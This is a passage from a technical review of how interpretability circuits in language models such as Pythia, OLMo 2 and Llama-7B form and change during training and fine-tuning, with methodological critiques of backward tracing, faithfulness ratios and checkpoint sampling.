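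In the constructed example, transplanting the final suppressor into the early model would raise the logit difference from −0.8 to +1.7 if the suppressor had its full effect there. But ablating the copier would also make the model prefer "Mary". A successful transplant therefore shows that the later parameters are enough to improve the early model, but not what caused the wrong preference. Dahiya and Blondin partly repaired early Pythia models with transplants, and tested separately for heads that copied the wrong name.

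A failed transplant is harder to interpret because the late head learned to read and write alongside other late components, and the early model may represent the same information differently. Improvement can also be non-specific, so Dahiya and Blondin tried transplants into unrelated heads as a control.

#### Swapping the unembedding

Researchers can also exchange the unembedding matrix, which *Learning to Read Out* calls the readout. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the last-layer hidden states at an earlier and a later checkpoint, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the readout's rows for one token. The token's logit is the dot product of the state and the row, so it changes by

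$$h_2 \cdot w_2 - h_1 \cdot w_1 = (h_2 - h_1) \cdot w_1 + h_1 \cdot (w_2 - w_1) + (h_2 - h_1) \cdot (w_2 - w_1)$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. The logits alone aren't enough to separate these terms. A readout swap isolates the second term by applying another checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state.

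Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 assigns a higher logit to "is" than to "are". Applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state reverses that order. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the subject's number from hidden states. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, the probes succeeded before the model's own readout, or that of any intermediate checkpoint, gave the correct verb the higher logit. The earlier layers may therefore have computed something useful even when the logit difference at an early checkpoint is near zero.

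### How backward tracing goes wrong

The mistake in the constructed example is selecting only survivors. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides a real case. Xu looked for induction heads at ten checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Each head's score was its attention to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, as a multiple of what uniform attention would give, and a head passed the screen if it scored at least 50. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint scored 165 and 156. By the end of training they scored 3 and 1, so a plot of the final induction heads would leave both out.

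Xu also reports that two of the three final induction heads in Pythia-1B had already passed the screen at step 3,000. Five heads passed at that step, so the early and final sets shared two of six heads in total, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Tracing the final heads backward yields only the first figure, because it misses the three early heads that are not in the final set. To detect this problem, researchers can measure the traced set's faithfulness at each checkpoint where the model has a clear preference. If the set accounts for little of that preference, something else is producing it.

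A second error is *assuming that a component's role or the sign of its effect stays constant*. For example, the effect of head L7H4 in Pythia-1B on bracket matching changed sign during training, which appears as a zero crossing in a plot of signed effects. The head's output need not have changed, because later layers may have begun to use the same output differently.

Researchers can also wrongly assume that the head at a given index has the same function throughout training. Some of the early induction heads that Xu followed became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. In Xu's group ablations, the heads that became sinks stopped contributing to induction, but those that found duplicate tokens still contributed, because finding the earlier occurrence is one step in induction. A head can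 therefore lose its characteristic attention pattern and remain part of the causal circuit. Researchers can catch the error by recording where the head attends and what it writes at each checkpoint, as well as its effect. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept their copying behaviour throughout training.

Dating a behaviour by the components that produce it at the final checkpoint can place it much too late. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000, but L13H7 became the leading head only by step 18,000. Someone who dated agreement by that change could place it up to 16,000 steps, or about 34 billion tokens, too late. Good performance before the supposed mechanism exists is the sign of this error.

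The last error is *assuming that components that emerge together caused one another*. On Xu's schedule for Pythia-1B, induction heads appear at step 3,000, along with large groups of heads that attend to the previous or current token and the first sizeable group of attention sinks. Their timing doesn't show which of them, if any, depended on the others. A common cause is also possible. *Learning to Read Out* found that the readout of Pythia models reorganises most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Changes in the readout during that period could raise both the logit difference and the heads' direct contributions to the logits, even if no head had changed.

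Ablating a head at a checkpoint tests whether the behaviour depends on that head at that point in training. To test whether the head's formation caused the behaviour to emerge, researchers have to change the training run. *Learning to Read Out* includes a small experiment of this kind on the readout. Its 31-million-parameter models started from the same parameters and were trained on the same data, but their readouts had different learning rates. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and made the model's answers agree with its hidden states sooner, with little effect on the final loss. This is better evidence of causation than matching curves, although the researchers trained each model only once.

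### Why rediscovery fails at weak checkpoints

Rediscovery doesn't favour survivors, but the usual measures of a circuit stop working when the model can barely do the task. The denominator of faithfulness is $m(M) - m(\varnothing)$, the full model's score minus the fully ablated model's, and at such checkpoints it can be tiny or negative. The following values are also invented:

| | Late | Near chance | Below chance |
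|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, $m(M)$ | 4.00 | 0.10 | −0.75 |
| Fully ablated, $m(\varnothing)$ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Circuit, $m(C)$ | 3.20 | 0.06 | −0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If sampling error could move the circuit's score by 0.05 either way, faithfulness at the late checkpoint would stay between 0.79 and 0.81. At the near-chance checkpoint, it could be anywhere from −0.13 to 1.13, so the reported 0.50 is almost uninformative.

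When the model performs below chance, the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is negative. The circuit in the last column has a faithfulness of 0.80 because it reproduces the model's preference for the wrong name. The circuit describes the model accurately, but it is not a circuit for solving IOI. A circuit that favoured the correct name, with a score of +0.45, would have a faithfulness of −0.50.

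Some searches look instead for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's raw score. Here the full model scores −0.75, so the threshold is −0.60. The fully ablated model scores 0.05, so a program that checks only whether the circuit's score is at least −0.60 will accept a circuit with no edges.

The measures in the agreement study have the same weakness. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues define necessity as the share of the preference for the correct verb that disappears when they replace a component's output with its mean. They define sufficiency as the shift in preference when they insert the component's activation from the other sentence of the pair, divided by the full difference in preference between the two sentences. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. That preference cancels out when averaged over equal numbers of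 singular and plural subjects, which leaves both denominators close to zero.

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at all 154 Pythia checkpoints. They say that early circuits are generally not meaningful where task performance is poor. They measured the stability of the IOI algorithm only after every type of head had appeared in the circuit, so that result doesn't cover earlier checkpoints.

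Researchers can still study weak checkpoints if they avoid the ratio. They can report $m(C) - m(\varnothing)$ with a confidence interval, rank components by the absolute size of their ablation effects, or compare output distributions using KL divergence. If the interval for the ratio's denominator includes zero, they shouldn't report a percentage. They can also split the prompts in half and run the search on each half at the same checkpoint. If the two circuits barely overlap, a small overlap between checkpoints isn't evidence that the mechanism changed.

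### Features learned across many checkpoints

All these designs track components, whose positions in the model stay fixed during training. Researchers who instead learn a separate dictionary of features at each checkpoint have to match the features across checkpoints, and two dictionaries can differ just because they were trained with different random seeds.

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. Ge and colleagues developed a version for activations in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. *Learning to Read Out* adapts it to the rows of the readout, so the input is the model's parameters and no text is needed. The reconstruction of token $v$'s row at checkpoint $t$ is

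$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)}\, D_f^{(t)}$$

Here $D_f^{(t)}$ is feature $f$'s direction at checkpoint $t$ and $b^{(t)}$ is a constant. The activation $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ equals a code $z_{v,f}$, which is the same at every checkpoint, if the feature's contribution at $t$ is large enough, and is zero otherwise. A feature therefore keeps its index across checkpoints, while its direction and its strength, the length of $D_f^{(t)}$, can change. Doubling all of a feature's codes and halving its directions leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the height of its strength curve is arbitrary and only the shape is meaningful.

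The researchers fitted dictionaries to 32 checkpoints of each of four models, three from Pythia and one from OLMo 2. The dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in the rows, using 1% to 2% of the features for an average row.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on activations from pairs and triplets of checkpoints. One feature responds to the word piece "ans", as in "vans". Its relative effect on the task fell from 0.53 after 1 billion tokens to 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. Features that responded to particular tokens generally gave way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had levelled off. Checkpoints further apart in training produced more dead features, which never activate, and slightly worse reconstructions.

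Since a crosscoder doesn't prioritize the final checkpoint, it can reveal features that have vanished by the end of training. But it is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so a direction that matters for one behaviour but explains little variance may get no feature. Researchers still have to ablate a feature to learn whether the model relies on it. In the version for the readout, a feature can switch off for a token at some checkpoints, but its relative strength across the tokens that remain active is fixed, so a direction that served mainly one token at first and mainly another later would need more than one feature.

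### Gaps between checkpoints

A series of checkpoints can only place a change between two saved steps. Xu's sample for Pythia-1B has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 3,000, and the induction score of L4H4 rises from 4 to 172 across that gap, so the change could have come at any point in 5.2 billion tokens of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also reports a separate check at step 1,000, which narrows the range for induction in general. The highest score of any head was already 125 at that step, so at least one induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens, although induction heads first appear in the main schedule at 6.3 billion.

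Wide gaps between checkpoints also make changes look abrupt. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads acting as attention sinks was 7% after 117 billion tokens and 70% after 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the sample. A steady rise over that interval, which is about half the length of an entire Pythia run, would give the same two readings as the sharp phase transition Xu describes. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has strong induction heads, so the public checkpoints don't capture their formation.

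If an effect lasts $d$ steps and checkpoints are $\Delta$ steps apart, the chance that at least one checkpoint falls within it is $d/\Delta$ when $d$ is less than $\Delta$, assuming the effect is equally likely to start at any point. An effect lasting 800 steps has an 80% chance of being caught at Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, but only a 32% chance in the gap between steps 512 and 3,000. Researchers can save effort by starting with a sparse sample and adding checkpoints wherever a measurement changes, but this misses effects that begin and end between two checkpoints with similar measurements.

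### Differences between training runs

Heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the 51-million-parameter model learned to repeat the secret code with all six random seeds, but different heads stood out each time. They were four heads in the first layer for seed 42 and four heads in the last two layers for seed 271.

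Xu also removed each of these two seeds' heads from the other's model. Removing seed 271's heads from seed 42's model had almost no effect. But removing seed 42's first-layer heads from seed 271's model cut its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing its own four heads did. This result contradicts a figure caption in the paper, which describes such cross-seed removals as having no effect.

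Xu infers that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads. That would be a surprising coincidence, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four of the layer's sixteen heads. Removing almost any four first-layer heads may simply damage seed 271's model. The random control reported for that seed can't rule this out, because it removed heads from the last two layers.

Researchers comparing runs should therefore match heads by function and compare the order in which those functions appear. Dahiya and Blondin did this with two GPT-2 runs, in which different heads became the main suppressor but the order of events was the same. In the agreement study, the set of three leading heads changed between steps 2,000 and 143,000 in every model, so the turnover in Pythia-1B is unlikely to be peculiar to one run.

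Additional runs also help identify accidents. In most of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell during the first half of training and then levelled off. In seeds 3 and 4, it rebounded sharply at steps 83,000 and 123,000, exactly when their training loss spiked. A researcher with only one of those two runs could have mistaken the rebound for a normal stage in the circuit's development.

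## Evidence that the algorithm lasts while its components change

Whether a circuit has changed between two checkpoints depends on how researchers describe it. Suppose one head copies the correct name at step 10,000, but by step 100,000 a head in another layer copies it instead. The lists of heads and edges have changed, but the list of component types has not, because the model still has a name mover head. The *algorithm*, meaning the sequence of operations and the information that passes between them, may also be the same, but only if the new name mover still relies on the S-inhibition heads to determine where it attends.

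Tigges and colleagues provide the main evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change. They conclude that analysing a model at one point in training may also give insight into earlier and later points. If this is right, the algorithm found in a final-checkpoint circuit, though not the list of heads, could explain much of the model's training history.

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

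They chose tasks that small models can learn and that other researchers had already studied:

| Task | Example prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt | Measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | "Mary" gives the drink | Logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" → "he" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" | Logit difference | 70 |
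| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → any number above 32 | The first year ends in 01 | Probability difference | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability difference | 200 |

The probability difference is the total probability of the valid answers minus the total probability of the invalid answers. Tigges and colleagues generally prefer the logit difference, but they use the probability difference for these two tasks because they have more than one valid answer.

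They measured performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's score. They used a binary search between one edge and 5% of the model's edges, testing a middle size and discarding half of the range at each step. This finds the true minimum only if larger circuits always score higher. Adding harmful heads to a circuit can lower its score, so some of the changes in circuit size between checkpoints may come from the search.

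All the models except the smallest ended training with similar scores on each task, and they rarely lost an ability they had learned. Larger models learned faster, but only up to a point. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it about as fast as the 160-million model.

The head types involved in these tasks also appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. *Successor heads*, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), emerged around the same time and contribute to the greater-than task. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance.

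Tigges and colleagues infer that these heads caused the performance to emerge, because the heads contribute most to the final score and appear at the right time. Path patching shows that performance depends on the heads once they exist, but timing alone can't show that their formation caused the performance to emerge.

### Heads that lose their roles

Performance stayed steady after this point, but the heads responsible for it changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. It was one of the model's strongest name movers, but it acted as one for less than a tenth of the training run, so tracing backward from the final checkpoint would miss it.

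Another handover came near the end of training, when L5H9, the model's main successor head, lost its successor behaviour just as L11H0 began to show more of it. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable through such changes, but they did not test this.

Tigges and colleagues' scores for these roles measure what a head does, not how much the task depends on it. The successor score, for example, is the fraction of test items, such as "April", for which the head raises the correct successor's logit more than any other candidate's. Total successor behaviour across the heads in the greater-than circuit eventually declined, while performance on the task held up. They suggest that fewer heads may have been performing this role, each with a larger effect on the logits. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this happened or whether the model had come to rely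 on something else.

### Measuring an algorithm with three ratios

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model performs IOI. They used path patching and worked backward from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. The circuit they found has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
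2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary".
3. Name mover heads raise the logit of "Mary", and *copy-suppression heads* lower the logit of "John".

A head type can appear in two models' circuits for the same task and have opposite effects on the score. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already likely to predict and lower those words' logits. In GPT-2 small, they hurt performance by lowering the correct name's logit. In Pythia they help, because the model already strongly predicts both names by that stage and the heads push down the more frequent one.

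The next step was to express each part of this description as a number that can be computed at any checkpoint. Let $e_h$ be the effect on the logit difference of patching head $h$ along the route in question, and let $K$ be the set of heads that pass a test for the expected type. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

A value of 70% means that heads of the expected type account for 70% of the total influence that heads exert along that route.

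| Route | Expected types | Test that a head must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Heads to logits | Name mover, copy-suppression | Copying or copy-suppression score above 10% |
| Heads to name movers | S-inhibition | Ablating its positional signal lowers the logit difference through the name movers and moves their attention from "Mary" to "John" |
| Heads to S-inhibition heads | Induction, duplicate-token | Above-average induction or duplicate-token score |

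The tests are rerun at every checkpoint, so $K$ can contain different heads at different times. Suppose that at an early checkpoint head A is a name mover with an effect of 1.5, head B has no recognised role and an effect of 0.1, and other unclassified heads contribute 0.4. The ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 75%. Later, B is the name mover with an effect of 1.8, A has no recognised role and an effect of 0.1, and the others contribute 0.5. The ratio is 1.8/2.4, again 75%. Tracing backward from B would account for only 5% of the total effect at the early checkpoint, and would miss that name movers had the same share at both checkpoints.

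#### What the ratios showed

Tigges and colleagues computed the ratios at every checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after its circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the one for name mover and copy-suppression heads was above 70%. None shifted greatly when individual heads changed roles.

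This is good evidence that the component types are stable. It also supports the claim that the algorithm is stable, because two of the ratios measure how one type affects another. If a model still had name movers but its S-inhibition heads no longer affected them, the second ratio would be low. The larger models had similar circuits, but they also used duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model did not.

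However, the ratios are a fairly easy test to pass. A head counts as a name mover if it passes Wang and colleagues' copying test for more than 10% of names, a threshold that even an average head in GPT-2 small may have met. The test for induction and duplicate-token heads requires only an above-average score, although the researchers also checked those heads' attention patterns by hand. If many heads pass a test, their share of the influence will be high whatever the algorithm is. Computing the same ratio for random groups with the same number of heads would show how much of the 50% or 70% is due to the number of heads that pass.

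A ratio of 50% also leaves half of the heads' influence unexplained. A second mechanism could have grown or shrunk within that half, as long as the overall shares stayed about the same. The ratios include only attention heads, so they wouldn't directly measure a change in what the MLPs compute.

The absolute values are also a problem, because the ratio could stay the same when a head changes from hurting the score to helping it. According to the main text, the calculation includes only heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference, which would prevent this. But the appendix's more detailed description also counts negative name movers among the classified heads. Reporting signed effects beside the ratios would have shown whether any head changed in this way.

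#### Where the measurements begin

The measurements start only once every component type is present in the circuit. Name movers first appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so the ratios leave out at least the first 2 billion. Tigges and colleagues consider the results of the early circuit searches generally not meaningful, so those can't be used for this period either. The study therefore covers well over nine-tenths of training for most models, but not the period when they acquired the behaviour or any earlier period when they favoured the wrong name.

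This analysis excludes the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned IOI. It also covers only one algorithm in one family of models, and the paper warns that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may develop differently. The other three tasks provide evidence about performance, head types and the contents of circuits, but not about whether the sequence of operations stayed the same.

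### How much the list of components changed

Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits' heads and MLPs using the Jaccard index. Circuits grew more similar to the final one as training went on, but components kept entering and leaving between checkpoints. Larger models had more stable circuits. The pronoun circuit still changed substantially late in training, which is a reason not to infer a stable circuit from stable performance.

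A weighted comparison of edges gave a smoother curve, in which similarity rose slowly and stayed high at the end. This suggests that many of the components that came and went had weak connections near the cut-off, although that wouldn't explain why a strong head such as L4H6 lost its role.

Circuit size varied without a clear pattern over training, but larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit components was 0.72 for IOI and agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. The researchers attribute this to larger models spreading the same role over more heads. If so, a large model can lose one of those heads with little effect on performance, and exactly which components are in its circuit matters less for explaining how it does the task.

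### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

On the bracket task, Ji and colleagues give a more detailed account of the final algorithm than the IOI ratios provide, but weaker evidence that it lasted. They assign 26 components of the 1-billion-parameter model to five stages:

- The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current bracket.
- The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads update a record of which brackets are open, called the stack.
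- Five later heads, including L7H4, read the type of the most recent open bracket.
- The MLP in layer 11 converts that type into the matching closing bracket.
- The last three MLPs adjust the prediction, on average by lowering the correct answer's advantage.

Removing the directions that encode the stack cut accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is the strongest evidence for these stages. That experiment used only the final checkpoint. The evidence for earlier checkpoints comes from ablating components and from linear probes of the residual stream.

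One probe used the stream in layer 2 to predict the distance to the most recent open bracket. On strings with two kinds of bracket, it explained 3% of the variance at step 0, 56% at step 2,000 and 68% at the end. On strings with four kinds, the figures were 23%, 64% and 59%. Most of this information was therefore available early and remained so for the rest of training.

But a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A similar probe for the number of open brackets explained 86% of the variance at step 0, when the parameters were random and the model could not do the task. The distance probe improved greatly with training, so it reflects something the model learned. Even so, matching the IOI evidence for a lasting algorithm would require running the stack-removal experiment on the bracket task at earlier checkpoints.

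Ablation results are much less stable. At step 1,000, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together raised the score by 0.15, so as a group they were slightly harmful. At step 8,000, the same intervention lowered it by 1.38. Across all 154 checkpoints, the joint effect peaked at step 15,000. It declined late in training, with almost no net change in the intact model's score.

L7H4's effect had turned harmful by step 32,000, yet it is one of the heads that supply evidence for the correct closing bracket in the final circuit. Its place in that circuit is therefore a poor guide to its effect at step 32,000. The head need not have reversed twice, though, because a head's direct evidence and the total effect of ablating it are different quantities.

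The bracket results are consistent with Tigges and colleagues' finding that the contributions of individual heads can change while performance stays steady. They go further by showing that even the effect of a fixed group of heads changed sign.

### Four trillion tokens of OLMo 2

Pythia's training run is short by current standards. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses ten checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which is described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Eight come from the main training stage, which covers about 4 trillion tokens, more than 13 times as many as a Pythia run. The other two come after *annealing*, a further stage in which the learning rate falls while the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of selected text.

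The researchers built circuits with EAP-IG as they had for the other models, but used 500 prompts per task and kept only the components chosen for at least 95% of the prompts. They then measured *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's chosen components that belonged to this common circuit. Reuse is measured across prompts at one checkpoint, so a fall in reuse doesn't by itself mean that the circuit changed from one checkpoint to the next.

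With the top 10% of components selected for each prompt, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and at most 7% on Boolean logic. The model has 272 components, so each prompt's selection contained about 27. The common circuit therefore had roughly 12 to 18 components early on, and 5 to 7 for IOI after the decline. At the end of the main stage, no component met the 95% rule for Boolean logic.

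High reuse early in training isn't good evidence of a well-formed mechanism. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and the coloured-objects task stayed near chance for most of the main stage, so the components shared across prompts can't have been a circuit for solving those tasks. They may have done general processing that every prompt needs. The later decline in reuse might mean that the model had learned to handle different prompts differently, or only that the scores were spread more evenly across components.

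#### The drop after annealing

IOI is the clearest case, because its circuit passed the necessity test throughout the main stage. For circuits built from the top 30% of components, necessity, again measured against removing a random set, stayed between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the stage. It fell to between 9% and 13% after annealing.

For nearly 4 trillion tokens of training before annealing, a compact set of components was especially important for IOI, but someone who studied only the annealed model might conclude that no such set had ever been. The evidence for stability before annealing is also limited, because researchers selected a new circuit at each checkpoint. The results show that some common set of components remained necessary, but not that the components stayed the same.

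The drop doesn't show that annealing replaced the algorithm. With the top 10% of components, reuse on IOI fell to 7%, which leaves about two components in the common circuit. If the larger circuits also shrank, the researchers were removing less of the model after annealing, so we would expect less damage. Backup components could also have become more effective, or the random sets more damaging. According to the paper, this small model is sensitive to the random control, since removing even a handful of random components substantially lowers its accuracy.

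On the coloured-objects task, annealing raised accuracy from 38% to as much as 98% and component reuse to between 30% and 33%. Removing the circuit built from the top 30% of components then cut accuracy to between 28% and 30%, whereas removing random sets left it between 38% and 63%. Annealing therefore made components more consistent across prompts for the coloured-objects task and less consistent for IOI. To find out what happened to the IOI mechanism, researchers could ablate the circuit from the end of the main stage in the annealed models and repeat the path-patching measurements before and after annealing.

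### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because the model can already do the task before the new training begins. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied *entity tracking*, the task of recalling which object is in which box, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

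They used path patching on 300 prompts to find a circuit in Llama-7B, a model from Meta. Its heads form four groups, which pass information along in sequence:

1. Heads at the first mention of "F" collect information about that part of the sentence.
2. Heads at the second "F" retrieve it.
3. Heads at the last token bring it to the place where the model must answer.
4. The final group uses it to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

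This route carries the correct object's position in the text, not the object's name. Path patching gave no clear rule for how many heads to include, so the researchers started with 90 and removed those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72.

They then tested the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna was trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them, while FLoat's training changed the parameters directly. The researchers replaced all other heads' outputs with means and left every MLP intact:

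| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the original 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored between 0% and 1%, so the original circuit's survival is not an accident of the test. Prakash and colleagues also found that the four groups did the same jobs in all four models. This stability of individual heads is stronger than the stability of types in Pythia, which is not surprising because fine-tuning changes a model much less than pretraining does.

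The shares in the last column overstate how much of the improvement the circuit explains. Goat's accuracy is 16 percentage points above Llama's, but the original 72 heads gain only 7 points when they run alone. In FLoat they gain 6 of the 16. More than half of the improvement therefore appears only when the other heads are also running.

A new search in the two arithmetic models supports this. It found circuits of 175 heads, which contained nearly all of the original 72. Some of the difference in size may come from how many heads the researchers chose to include, but the result suggests that fine-tuning both strengthened the old circuit and added to it. Testing only the old circuit in the new models, a form of forward tracing, would have missed the additional heads.

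Prakash and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' better performance mainly to improved positional information. As part of their evidence, they copied circuit activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which improved its performance. The models must therefore represent the information in compatible ways. But the copied activations also reflect the effects of earlier components, so the experiment can't show that the original 72 heads produced the improvement by themselves.

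Llama-7B already got two-thirds of the prompts right before fine-tuning, so these results concern how further training modifies a working circuit. The IOI ratios also begin after the circuit has formed, so both sets of results are evidence for continuity only once the model can already do the task.

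## A case in which the final circuit hides the early cause

The invented copier and suppressor have close counterparts in real models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin studied a short period early in training when Pythia models give the repeated name in an IOI prompt a higher logit than the correct name. They found a group of heads that causes this preference, and a different head that matters most after training.

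### A drop below chance

The models start near 50% forced-choice accuracy, as one would expect from random parameters. Accuracy then falls well below 50% before rising to nearly 100%. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the *floor*:

| Model | Floor | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference at the floor | Logit difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Step 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | 3.790 |
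| Pythia-410M | Step 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | 3.093 |
| Pythia-1B | Step 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | 3.226 |

Over the same period, the models got better at predicting ordinary text. For the 160-million-parameter model, the average loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.80 at step 5,000. The loss curve therefore does not show that anything went wrong on IOI.

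The drop also appears in other training runs and with other prompts. Nine PolyPythia runs of the same size all fell below chance, with floors between 14.7% and 36.3%. With new names and new templates, the original model still scored 34.2% at its floor. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, it preferred the correct name in only one. Picking the worst checkpoint and reporting its score on the same prompts could exaggerate the drop, so Dahiya and Blondin chose the floor with one set of names and tested it with another. Both sets gave the same checkpoint.

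However, the drop is in the preference between two unlikely words. At the 160M floor, "John" had a mean probability of 0.0238 and "Mary" 0.0118. The most probable next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so the model would rarely have completed the sentence with the wrong name. An explanation must account for why "John" was about twice as probable as "Mary", since a model that had learned nothing about the task would have given them equal probability.

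### The second "John"

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for the part of the prompt responsible. They ran "Mary and John … Alice gave a drink to", saved the residual stream at the position of "Alice", and put it in place of the stream at S2 in the run on the original prompt. They did this in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. They then repeated the experiment with norm-matched noise, at S2 and at three other positions. These are the changes in logit difference, where a positive number means that the replacement helped:

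| Position | Replacement | Change at the floor | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| S2 | Noise | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| S1 | Noise | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| IO | Noise | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after S1 | Noise | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Disrupting the state at S2 improves performance at the floor but greatly harms it at the end of training. Replacing the state with noise has almost the same effect as replacing it with the state from the matched prompt, so the early improvement can't have come from "Alice" competing with "John".

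The reversal could also come from general damage to the model, but the results at other positions are evidence against this. If any damage pulled the logit difference towards zero, it would raise a negative value and lower a positive one, which would look like a reversal. At the floor, however, noise at IO or at the token after S1 made an already negative logit difference more negative.

The effect at S1 is larger than the effect at S2 at the floor and hardly changes during training. The first "John" apparently supports the wrong answer throughout, while the second changes from a source of error into information the model needs.

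Replacing the whole state can't show which property of S2 lowered accuracy, but editing the prompt suggests that the repetition was involved. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a third name, accuracy at the 160M floor rose from 30.9% to 50.4%, almost exactly chance. Most of the change came from a fall of 0.681 in the logit of "John", while the logit of "Mary" rose by 0.152. The same edit helped in all nine PolyPythia runs. But it both removes the repetition and changes which name appears at S2, so it doesn't fully separate the two effects.

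### Heads that copy the wrong name

To find the components responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output at the floor, one head at a time. They kept a head if the replacement raised both the correct name's probability and its margin over the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In the 160M model, 21 of 144 heads passed. They then fixed this list so they couldn't adjust it to improve later results.

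They divided the remaining names and templates into two groups with no overlap. They used the first group to build prompts in which no name repeats, and averaged each listed head's output at END over these prompts, including both name orders. This average, which they call the *control mean*, doesn't favour any particular name. They then ran ordinary IOI prompts from the second group and replaced the outputs of all the listed heads at END with their control means. This removes what each head contributes for the particular prompt and keeps its average contribution when no name repeats.

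The correct name gained on the repeated name in all four models they tested, including their own retrained 160M model. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| Model at its floor | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 | +0.804 [0.529, 1.132] | +0.501 [0.209, 0.846] |
| Retrained 160M | 12 | +0.180 [0.004, 0.362] | +0.115 [−0.072, 0.292] |
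| Pythia-410M | 17 | +0.285 [0.179, 0.388] | +0.226 [0.103, 0.345] |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | +0.381 [0.165, 0.640] | +0.139 [−0.064, 0.404] |

In the released 160M model, the improvement is about as large as the deficit of 0.753. In the 410M model, it is well under half of the deficit, so other components probably contribute. These comparisons are rough because the prompts differ from those used to measure the floor.

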